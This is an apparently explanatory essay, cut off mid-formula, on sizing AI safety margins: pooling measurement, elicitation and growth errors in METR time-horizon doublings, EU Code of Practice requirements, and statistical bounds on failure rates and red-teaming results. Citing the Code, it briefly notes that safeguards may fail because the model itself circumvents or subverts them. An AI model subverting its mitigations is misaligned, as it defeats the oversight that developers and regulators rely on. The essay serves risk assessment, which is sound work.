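# Combining Several Sources of Error into One Safety Margin for Deployed AI Systems

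## What a safety margin is and which errors it must cover

A safety margin is the distance kept between an estimate and the limit that the true value must not cross, to allow for error in the estimate. Some AI companies call it a "safety buffer". Engineers keep such margins for bridges, aircraft and reactors. For an AI system, the estimate usually comes from evaluations, the tests that a developer runs before release. The limit is the level of ability or risk beyond which the developer or a regulator will not accept the system as it stands.

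The estimate can be wrong for several reasons at once, and a single margin has to cover them all. Each identifiable reason is called an error source. Testers may fail to draw out everything the system can do. The system may improve after the test because someone gives it better tools or trains it further. Safeguards that worked in the laboratory may fail in use. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand.

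### A decision made without a margin

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable patterns for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. In one pattern, risk is accepted by threshold, meaning the developer estimates the risk and accepts the system if the estimate is below a limit. In the paper's example, the estimated risk is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25, so the system passes.

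The comparison does not show how likely it is that the true risk is above 0.25. Suppose the figure is the share of test runs in which the system failed. Nine failures in 50 runs and 900 failures in 5,000 both give 0.18, so the rule accepts both. But a system that really fails a quarter of the time would show nine or fewer failures in 50 runs about one time in six, and would almost never show 900 or fewer in 5,000. More runs do not correct every error. If the testers used clumsy prompts, or the system has gained new tools since the tests, 5,000 runs give a precise estimate of the wrong failure rate.

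The limit of 0.25 may already include some slack, if whoever chose it set it below the level they feared. This is a legitimate way to keep a margin, but it works only if someone has recorded how much slack there is and which errors it covers. Otherwise, the next person who reviews the decision may count the same slack twice or use it up without noticing.

### The basic terms in one example

With the same numbers, suppose the developer has used this test on ten earlier systems and has since learned each one's true risk from experience in the field. The error is the true risk minus the estimate, so a positive error means the system was riskier than estimated. From smallest to largest, the ten errors are −0.02, 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.16.

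The bias is the expected size and direction of the error. Here the test reads too low by 0.04 on average. A known bias should be corrected. Doing so raises the best guess for the new system to 0.22 and shrinks the distance to the limit from 0.07 to 0.03.

The standard deviation measures how far the errors typically fall from their expected value, and for these ten errors it is about 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.03 below the limit, which is less than one standard deviation.

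A quantile is the value that a random quantity stays below with a stated probability. Nine of the ten past errors are 0.08 or less, so 0.08 is a rough 90 percent quantile. The exceedance probability is the probability that the true value lies beyond the limit despite the margin. Two of the ten errors were larger than 0.07, the distance between 0.18 and 0.25, so the exceedance probability is roughly 20 percent.

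Now the developer can state a rule that has some content. If the chance of crossing the limit is to be no more than about one in ten, the margin must be 0.08, and the rule becomes:

estimate + margin ≤ limit

With these numbers, 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the system fails. To pass, it would have needed an estimate of 0.17 or lower. The other common way to build the margin is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the bias. The decision-maker picks this multiple, called the coverage factor, to reach a stated probability of staying within the limit.

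Ten cases are enough to support a one-in-ten target, but not a much stricter one such as one in a thousand. The single error of 0.16 accounts for more than half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). An eleventh case could easily change every figure in the example.

### A margin on capability and a margin on failure

Decisions about AI systems involve two different distances, and people often call both of them "the margin".

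A capability margin is the distance between the ability measured in tests and a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. Doublings of the capability measure are a convenient unit for this margin because they turn a ratio into a distance that one can add to and subtract from. If the threshold is set at tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours, and a system manages 8-hour tasks in testing, the system is two doublings below the threshold.

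A failure margin is the difference between the estimated failure rate and the rate the decision-maker tolerates. The failure rate is the probability of a harmful failure per query, task or hour of use. Where some failures do much more harm than others, the comparison has to use expected or worst plausible losses instead of rates.

The two margins support different arguments. While a system is below the threshold, the developer argues that it cannot do the harm in question, and weak testing or later improvement could undermine that argument. Once the system is above the threshold, the developer has to argue that the safeguards hold, which depends on how often they fail and how bad the failures are. One margin cannot be converted into the other. A system two doublings short of a threshold for building weapons may still fail far too often at the ordinary work people give it. *Open Problems in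 Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of where AI practice falls short of established risk management, notes that developers mostly decide by capability thresholds and cautions that capability tests do not by themselves measure the risk a model poses.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of error in its general case for margins. It recommends that governments and developers set thresholds very conservatively, because risk estimates are uncertain and tests do not bring out all of a model's capabilities, while leaving room to revise the thresholds as assessments and safeguards improve. Its example for capability is a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert, especially for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download, since the developer can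 neither monitor nor withdraw such a model. On a scale where ability can double, halfway to expert level is one doubling short of it. Whether one doubling is enough depends on how wrong the tests can be, and the paper gives no error estimate to support the halfway mark.

Raman and colleagues also describe two ways to compare measured uplift with a threshold. Uplift is the amount by which help from an AI system improves what people can do. A developer can check whether the average uplift is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of its confidence interval is. Using the average repeats the comparison of 0.18 with 0.25. Using the upper end is stricter. For nine failures in 50 runs, a 95 percent interval reaches to about 0.31, so the system would not pass. If the interval overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues want more testing with a larger sample. That is good advice for error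 that comes from having too few runs, but this is the only error such an interval covers. It does not widen to account for poor prompts or a safeguard that will fail next month.

Their proposal for safeguards is blunter. They argue that some thresholds should give no credit to a model's safeguards, because users could get around virtually all of them as of February 2025. This amounts to assuming that the safeguards will certainly fail. Decision-makers then don't have to make the difficult estimate of how likely failure is, but the rule will also hold back systems whose safeguards substantially reduce risk.

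### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a safety margin. The chapter covers the most advanced models and what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risks, roughly harms on a very large scale. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code was published on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

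Measure 4.1 of that chapter covers how a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The provider must first define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be defined with reference to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The provider then applies these tiers "incorporating a safety margin", which must be appropriate for the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty.

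The sources of the risk may change after the assessment. The Code's example is an improvement in capability after testing. Other parts of the chapter help providers account for such changes by requiring them to describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

The assessment itself may be wrong. The Code mentions under-elicitation, which leaves an elicitation gap between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists common causes, such as giving the model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools in the test than it will have in use. The Code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which the ten past errors above represent. Assessment error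 also includes rare failures that a test was too small to catch, although the Code does not mention these specifically.

Finally, the mitigations may work less well than the provider believes, because people or the model itself circumvent, deactivate or subvert them. Providers must include in their reports a comparison between the risk with the safeguards in place and the risk from the model at its fullest capability, which readers can use to judge how much this error could matter.

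The safety margin affects whether a provider may go ahead, because Measure 4.2 allows this only if the provider has found the risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the provider can foresee that they soon will be, it must take steps such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The justification must include details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

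The Code gives no rule for combining the three uncertainties, no minimum size for the margin, and no probability that the margin should achieve. Suppose a provider puts each uncertainty at one doubling. If it adds them, it keeps a margin of three doublings. If it treats them as independent errors and takes the square root of the sum of their squares, it keeps about 1.7. If it reasons that only the largest matters, it keeps one. In each case the provider could write that it had taken all three into account. The Code also allows providers to express their risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A provider cannot subtract a margin from a word, so it can only apply one by acting as though the risk were one grade higher.

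By early December 2026, the AI Office appears not to have published guidance that fills this gap. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) interprets a different commitment, on who within a company is responsible for risk. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to ensure they apply the Code consistently. According to CADE's summary, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the taskforce's 17 July 2026 meeting covered monitoring after release and clauses that let a provider proceed when a competitor deploys something unsafe. The summary does not mention margins.

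The requirement now has some force, because the AI Office's powers to enforce the Act against providers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission can demand documents that show compliance with Article 55, which the Safety and Security chapter is meant to satisfy. So a provider may have to defend a margin for which no official method exists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in April 2026 that developers often fail to incorporate the margins that regulatory texts require.

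### The order of the work

Whoever sets a margin therefore has to choose a method and be able to explain it. The first step is to estimate a bias and a standard deviation for each error source, all in the same unit so that they can be combined. Combining them gives a first figure for the margin. The next step is to test the assumptions behind that figure, chiefly that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. If the errors or the losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, the margin needs a correction, which can be much larger than the original figure. The last step is to have the margin reviewed, if possible by someone other than the person who set it, and to repeat the review whenever the system, its tools or its safeguards change.

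## Putting a size on each source of error

Few developers have a long record of how wrong their tests were, so most have to estimate the size of each error from published measurements. These vary widely in quality. The best are for measurement error, because METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes its estimates with error bars and has written at length about what could be wrong with them.

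### Measurement error

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The 50% time horizon is the time people typically take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks against the clock, runs the model several times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length:

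chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon describes the tasks' difficulty in terms of how long they take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

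The error bars on these estimates have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, according to one of the metric's creators at METR. They were wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes and a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The same researcher said they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

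That interval extends 3 hours below the estimate and more than 15 hours above it. A single standard deviation in hours would treat both sides alike and put the lower end below zero. In doublings, the interval extends 1.4 below and 2.1 above, which is still lopsided but much less so. A more basic reason to use a logarithmic scale is that these errors multiply. Better tools raise a model's ability by some factor, and growth over time compounds. The errors add when measured in doublings, which pooling requires.

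Two formulas do the conversion:

error in doublings = log₂(true value / estimate)

standard deviation ≈ log₂(upper end / lower end) / 3.92

The divisor is 3.92 because a 95% interval of a normal distribution is 3.92 standard deviations wide. An interval that extends a factor of two each way has a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 has one of 0.89. A safety margin only has to guard against the true value being higher than the estimate, so it is safer to divide the upper half of a lopsided interval by 1.96. This raises the figure for Opus 4.5 to 1.06.

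The error bars have grown because models have become too capable for the tests. Understanding AI reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The model fails so few tasks that the results barely constrain the upper end of the estimate. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A developer whose model is beyond that point cannot take a standard deviation from this test.

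### What the error bars leave out

METR calculates its intervals by resampling its own data. It repeatedly draws task families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time. The intervals therefore reflect chance in which tasks are in the test and how the model did on each attempt, but not errors in the method itself. In March 2026 METR published a note estimating the size of several such errors. A fitting mistake prompted the note, and correcting that mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last column below converts the note's figures to doublings. A minus sign means the model would be less capable than the published number implies.

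| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% time horizon | In doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test (already in the error bars) | Often a factor of 2 either way | ±1 |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | 0 to −0.6 |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | Little change for most models, 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 0, or −0.7 |
| Noise in the task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models; anything from 0 to 60% is possible | −0.5 (0 to −1.3) |

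METR's analyst is least sure about the noise in task lengths. About 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of the true length, by the note's estimate. Where nobody has completed a task, METR relies on a researcher's guess, which is noisier still. The longest task estimates are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the inflation, the analyst added more noise, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This cut the horizon for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

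The same note shows how easily one error can be counted twice. Using a curve with the same slope for every model lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 30%, and correcting the standard curve for noise lowers it by 36%. Applying both reductions in turn would give about 5 hours 20 minutes, a change of −1.2 doublings. But when METR made both changes together, the result was 7 hours 51 minutes, a change of only −0.6 doublings, because the two corrections largely fix the same fault. The 40% drop from excluding public tasks is also mostly counted already. METR suspects that it reflects the influence of a handful of tasks, which the error bars include.

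Nearly all of these corrections would lower the estimate, but the range for each includes zero. It is therefore more prudent for a developer to set the bias to zero, and record that the margin may be larger than necessary, than to claim a negative bias and keep a smaller margin.

Repeating the measurement with different tasks is a more direct check. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. These are changes of 0.6, 0.2, −0.6 and −1.2 doublings, roughly what we would expect from a standard deviation between half a doubling and one doubling. The old and new sets share many tasks, so the changes probably understate the error.

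The definition of success can matter more than any of this. An independent reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, put the 80% horizon of a recent model, apparently Opus 4.5, at about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task. METR's figure was 42 minutes, three doublings higher on the same data. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model, which gave about twice METR's figures for recent models. The reanalysis defines the horizon in two ways, which agree exactly at 50% success, so a developer that sets a threshold in time horizons would do well to use the 50% horizon. That horizon is still only for software work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and error bars don't account for using one domain as a stand-in for another.

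### Tests that report only the highest level reached

In many tests for dangerous abilities, evaluators give the model increasingly hard tasks and report the highest level it was seen to reach, rather than a curve. This result is a lower bound on the model's ability, so its bias cannot be zero.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a theoretical model of how far test results fall short of an AI system's true level of danger. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect and assume there are no false alarms. If tests detect danger at a constant rate k per level, the chance that the result falls short by more than s levels is e^(−ks). The average shortfall settles at 1/k. Because the shortfall follows an exponential distribution, its standard deviation is also 1/k, so the larger the average shortfall, the more it varies.

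In their illustration, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. With a detection rate of 0.5 per level, the average shortfall is two levels, and there is a chance of just under 10% that the tests have still not detected the crossing when models reach level 10. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built the harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. If the threshold itself is in the thinly tested region, the chance is more than 80%.

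These numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the real ones will usually be hard to find. An evaluator could get a rough figure by rerunning an old test on models that others have since studied more thoroughly. The average amount by which the test's results fall short of the later findings estimates 1/k. Even without that figure, the result implies that the bias will jump when models reach levels for which there are few tests, so a record from weaker models will be too reassuring.

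### The elicitation gap

To size an elicitation gap, the evaluator has to know how the model would have performed with better elicitation. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to do this across many techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They gathered published results on ways to improve a finished model, such as giving it tools, prompting it to reason step by step, or having it write many answers and pick the best. They compared these techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to get the same improvement without the technique.

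In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second, specially trained copy chose among them. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters working without such help. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques had gains above 5-fold and many above 20-fold, while any extra training they needed typically took less than 1% as much computing power as the original training.

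There are good reasons not to copy these figures into a margin. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that people who invent a technique tend to report the benchmarks on which it does best. The gain from step-by-step prompting was more than 9 in one family of models and much less in another. The figures are also in the wrong units for a margin. A gain of 5 is equivalent to five times the training compute, or 2.3 doublings, and the study gives no rate for converting compute into time horizon or any other measure of capability.

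The study also proposed that developers keep a "safety buffer" below the capability level that causes concern. Its example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks. A lenient pass mark like this creates a margin, but nobody can tell how large it is without knowing how success varies with difficulty.

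Some of the 2023 gap has since closed. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) reports that by October 2025 developers were training all the major general-purpose models to reason, so testers no longer have to remember to ask for it. It also notes that the large gains that year came mostly without bigger training runs, so methods applied late in development still matter a great deal.

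Careful evaluators also do more to find a model's full ability. METR first tries a model on a small development set, where it chooses the scaffold (the program that gives the model tools and manages its work) and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the main test on separate tasks. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR also tried Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence that the gap is small for coding tasks when a skilled evaluator has time to prepare. But the comparison covers only one model and two ready-made setups, and it does not measure what someone could achieve by training the model further.

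A developer can collect better data by testing several models twice on the same tasks, once with its routine setup and once after a team has spent a few weeks trying to get the highest score. The average difference in doublings is the bias, and the spread of the differences is the standard deviation. Using the same tasks both times removes much of the luck of task selection, which the measurement error already includes. The developer should also run both tests with safeguards switched off. Otherwise refusals will look like a lack of ability and will be counted again when the developer sizes the safeguards.

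### Growth after the test

The growth a developer expects between the test and the end of the period the approval covers is a bias. The standard deviation comes from the errors in past growth forecasts.

METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had been doubling every six to seven months. In the nine months after the paper appeared, they rose about sixfold, or 2.6 doublings. The trend would have predicted 1.3 to 1.5, so the forecast was too low by more than one doubling. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put the doubling time for models from 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. On METR's larger set of tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set.

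The uncertainty reported with a fitted trend is much too small to use as the standard deviation. The reanalysis of METR's data put the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1, which is only 0.84 to 1.16 doublings over 4.3 months. But that interval assumes growth stays exponential, and three other growth curves fit the same data equally well. On the exponential curve, models reach a one-month horizon in September 2028, ten months later than on an accelerating one.

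The pace picked up in 2026, at least at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of access to internal data, concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the report's estimate that growth on a combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

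The estimate also depends on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the judgement behind this range.

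Forecasters had again expected less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Two misses in the same direction are limited evidence, but they are a reason to base the bias on the recent pace rather than the long-run average.

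The error also matters in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Growth and elicitation are easy to confuse because a new tool can count as either. The difference it makes belongs to the elicitation gap if the tool existed at the time of the test and the testers did not use it, and to growth if someone invented it later. Which growth to count depends on what the approval covers. METR's trend runs across successive models, so it suits an approval that will also cover the developer's updates. If the approval is for one frozen version, only new tools, prompts and further training by users can improve it, and the trend will probably be too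 high.

### Failure rates from small samples

For a failure margin, the estimate is a rate and the first problem is sample size. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures. The usual 95% interval, based on the normal distribution, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the observed failure rate and n the number of tests. With p equal to zero, the interval has zero width. Taken literally, the developer would be certain that the system never fails.

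The exact 95% upper bound is the highest failure rate that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests. Solving (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05 gives p = 0.30%. For n tests with no failures, 3/n is a good approximation when n is large. Statistical software often reports a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5% at each end and puts the upper end at 0.37%. Only the upper end matters for a safety limit, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice, but the developer should state which it used.

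The normal interval can be unreliable even when an evaluation finds some failures. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they knew. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often.

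Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal interval, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate as equally likely and updates on the results. They consider the exact method too cautious for general use, but caution is less of a fault in a safety margin. After 1,000 clean tests, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 0.27%, yet a system with a true failure rate of 0.28% would pass those tests about 6% of the time.

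The Bayesian method has the advantage of also giving a bias and a standard deviation. After 1,000 clean tests, the expected failure rate is 0.1% and the standard deviation is also about 0.1%. So the observed rate of zero is, on average, 0.1 percentage points too low.

This assumes that the tests are independent, and test prompts often are not. If the developer made its 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 originals, the model may respond the same way to every rewording of an original. In the worst case, there are only 50 independent tests and the upper bound is 5.8%. The standard correction for grouped questions doesn't help, because it also gives an interval of zero width when there are no failures. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

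The bound also applies only to queries like those in the test, and it shrinks slowly as tests are added. Showing a failure rate below one in a million this way would take about three million tests without a failure, so very rare failures need other methods.

### What red-teaming can size

In red-teaming, people try to get around a system's safeguards as an attacker would. A successful attack proves there is a way through, but a lack of success is much harder to turn into a number.

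If 200 attempts fail, the exact upper bound on the chance of success is 1.5% per attempt. This bound is valid for attempts by people with the same skill, time and ideas as the testers. Real attackers differ from a random sample of such people because they choose the methods that seem most likely to work, learn from each other, and keep going. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a red team making 200 attempts would find nothing about four times in five. A thousand attempts by users would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and once one user publishes the method, it will work for many others.

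Red-teaming can show how much effort a known type of attack takes and whether a repair has worked, but it cannot give the probability that someone will defeat the safeguards with an attack the testers did not think of. A better basis for estimating that probability is how many similar safeguards there have been and how many were defeated within a period as long as the approval will last.

The damage if the safeguards fail is easier to find. It is the difference between the system's risk with and without safeguards, which the EU's Code of Practice already requires providers to report. If the safeguards reduce harmful answers by a factor of 16, or four doublings, and two of twenty earlier safeguards failed within the period, the bias is 10% of four doublings, or 0.4 doublings, and the standard deviation is 1.2 doublings.

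Those two figures are correct but describe this error badly, because it is zero nine times out of ten and four doublings the tenth time. A coverage factor of 1.64, which gives 95% coverage under a normal distribution, would set the margin at about 2.4 doublings. That is more than the developer needs if the safeguards hold and much too little if they fail. To stay within the limit 95% of the time, the developer needs a margin of the full four doublings. It is clearer to treat a broken safeguard as a separate scenario and check whether the system would be acceptable in it.

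### Inputs for a running example

The following figures are illustrative. They describe a capability margin, so safeguards and failure rates are not included.

| Error source | Bias (doublings) | Standard deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 0 | 0.5 |
| Growth after the test | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Elicitation gap | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The figure for measurement error is METR's historical factor of two in either direction, which suits a model in the middle of the range of tasks. For a model near the top, such as Claude Opus 4.5, a figure of about 1 would be more realistic.

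One doubling takes about 4.3 months at METR's 131-day doubling time. The standard deviation comes from a single forecast, which was 1.1 to 1.3 doublings too low over nine months. If that error came from the growth rate, it would be 0.5 to 0.6 doublings over 4.3 months. A repeat of the acceleration at Anthropic would use up most of the allowance, because growth at 1.9 times the expected pace would produce an error of 0.9 doublings, or one and a half standard deviations, if the index METR used moves in step with time horizons.

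The elicitation figures have the weakest support. A bias of 0.5 means a determined team would get about 1.4 times the measured horizon out of the model. METR's check with Claude Code suggests a smaller factor, and the 2023 study suggests it could be much larger. The standard deviation is the largest of the three because few paired tests exist.

For example, a model with a measured horizon of 8 hours is two doublings below a threshold of 32 hours. The biases add up to 1.5 doublings, so the best guess for the model's true ability at the end of the period is about 23 hours. That leaves a margin of half a doubling, which is less than the combined spread of all three errors, about 1.1 doublings if they are independent.

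## Pooling independent errors by the root of the sum of squares

The three standard deviations in the running example add up to 1.9 doublings, but the combined standard deviation is only about 1.1 because independent errors partly cancel. The test result may be too low while the growth forecast is too high, and the three errors will rarely all be large and in the same direction. Root-sum-of-squares pooling is the standard way to calculate the combined standard deviation.

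### Deriving the rule

The total error is the sum of the separate errors:

E = E₁ + E₂ + E₃

The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, so the biases add directly. This holds even when the errors are related. What remains is the amount by which each error differs from its bias. Call these deviations d₁, d₂ and d₃. The variance of the total is the average of (d₁ + d₂ + d₃)², and multiplying out the square gives

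d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + 2d₁d₂ + 2d₁d₃ + 2d₂d₃

The averages of the squared terms are the three variances. The average of a product such as d₁d₂ is a covariance, which is positive if the two errors tend to go the same way and zero if they are uncorrelated. Without correlation the products drop out, and the pooled standard deviation is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

With perfect correlation, the standard deviations would simply add up to 1.9. The margin is the sum of the biases plus the coverage factor, k, times the pooled standard deviation:

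margin = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃) + k × σ

Adding the variances requires the errors to be uncorrelated and their variances to be finite, but the errors can have distributions of any shape. Normality matters only when someone attaches a probability to k. If the total error is normal, the true value stays within the margin 95% of the time with k = 1.645. If it is not, the margin is still 1.645 standard deviations, but the probability may not be 95%, and with a heavy tail it can be very different.

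### The running example at 95%

The squares of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.64. They add up to 1.25, and the square root is 1.118. The biases add up to 1.5, so the margin at 95% is

1.5 + 1.645 × 1.118 = 3.34 doublings

or a factor of about 10. The table gives the same calculation for stricter targets, together with the highest measured time horizon that a developer could accept under a 32-hour threshold.

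| Probability of staying within the limit | Coverage factor | Margin in doublings | As a factor | Highest acceptable measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.645 | 3.34 | 10 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 2.326 | 4.10 | 17 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.090 | 4.95 | 31 | 1 hour 2 minutes |

The 8-hour model is only two doublings below the threshold and fails at every level. On these figures, its true ability has about a one in three chance of being over the threshold by the end of the approval period.

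A more cautious developer might work out a 95% allowance for each error and add the three together. This gives 1.5 + 1.645 × 1.9 = 4.63 doublings, a factor of about 25, and lowers the highest acceptable measurement to 1 hour 18 minutes. If the errors are independent and normal, this larger margin achieves 99.7% instead of the intended 95%. The extra margin protects against all three errors being large in the unsafe direction at once, so it is worth having only if that is a real possibility.

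The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a mixture of pooling and adding errors. Its *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) covers the readings at which a reactor's automatic protection acts, which must be far enough from the safety limit to allow for instrument errors. Under the industry standard that the NRC endorses, engineers pool random, independent errors and may add any that are dependent, not random or not normally distributed. Each random error needs an allowance that covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence. If there is too little data for that, engineers must choose a bounding value and document their reasons.

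An AI developer could also leave the elicitation gap, which has the weakest data, out of the pool and add it separately. Pooling only measurement and growth gives an allowance of 1.28 doublings. Adding 1.32 for elicitation and 1.5 for the biases brings the margin to 4.10 doublings. If the elicitation error isn't normally distributed, 1.32 may not be enough, and the developer should replace it with a bounding value.

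### The largest error dominates

Squaring gives large errors more weight. Elicitation accounts for 42% of the sum of the standard deviations but 51% of the pooled variance. This affects how much a developer gains by reducing each error:

| Error source | Standard deviation | Share of variance | Margin if the standard deviation is halved | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation gap | 0.8 | 51% | 2.94 | 0.40 |
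| Growth after the test | 0.6 | 29% | 3.13 | 0.21 |
| Measurement | 0.5 | 20% | 3.20 | 0.14 |

Even a perfect measurement would reduce the margin by only 0.19 doublings, less than half the reduction from halving the elicitation error. So in this example, running more tasks is of little use until paired tests have measured the elicitation gap more precisely. This priority changes for a model near the top of METR's range, where the standard deviation for measurement is closer to 1. Measurement error then makes up half of the variance, and the margin rises to 3.83 doublings.

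Reducing a bias shrinks the margin more, because biases add in full. If the developer approves the model for about two months instead of four, the growth bias falls from 1.0 to 0.5 doublings. If the forecast error comes from a wrong growth rate, its standard deviation also halves, and the margin shrinks by 0.71 doublings in total. This is the easiest change in this example, since it only requires an earlier review.

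It is less clear how forecast errors build up over longer periods. Nuclear engineers have had the same problem with instruments that drift. In the NRC's example, a manufacturer specifies drift of 0.25% per six months, but the plant will go 24 months between calibrations. Adding the four periods gives 1%, while pooling them gives 0.5%. The NRC and the industry have discussed which is right. Pooling makes sense if each period's drift is independent of the others, and adding makes sense if the instrument keeps drifting in the same direction. The recent forecasts of AI progress described above were too low twice in a row, which suggests that the errors persist. A developer extending an approval should therefore increase the growth error in proportion to time, not to the square root of time.

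### The measurement guide behind the rule

The usual authority for pooling errors this way is the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, which laboratories use for everything from lengths to temperatures. The current text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies. It has a more general formula that also works when the errors are in different units:

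σ² = (c₁σ₁)² + (c₂σ₂)² + (c₃σ₃)²

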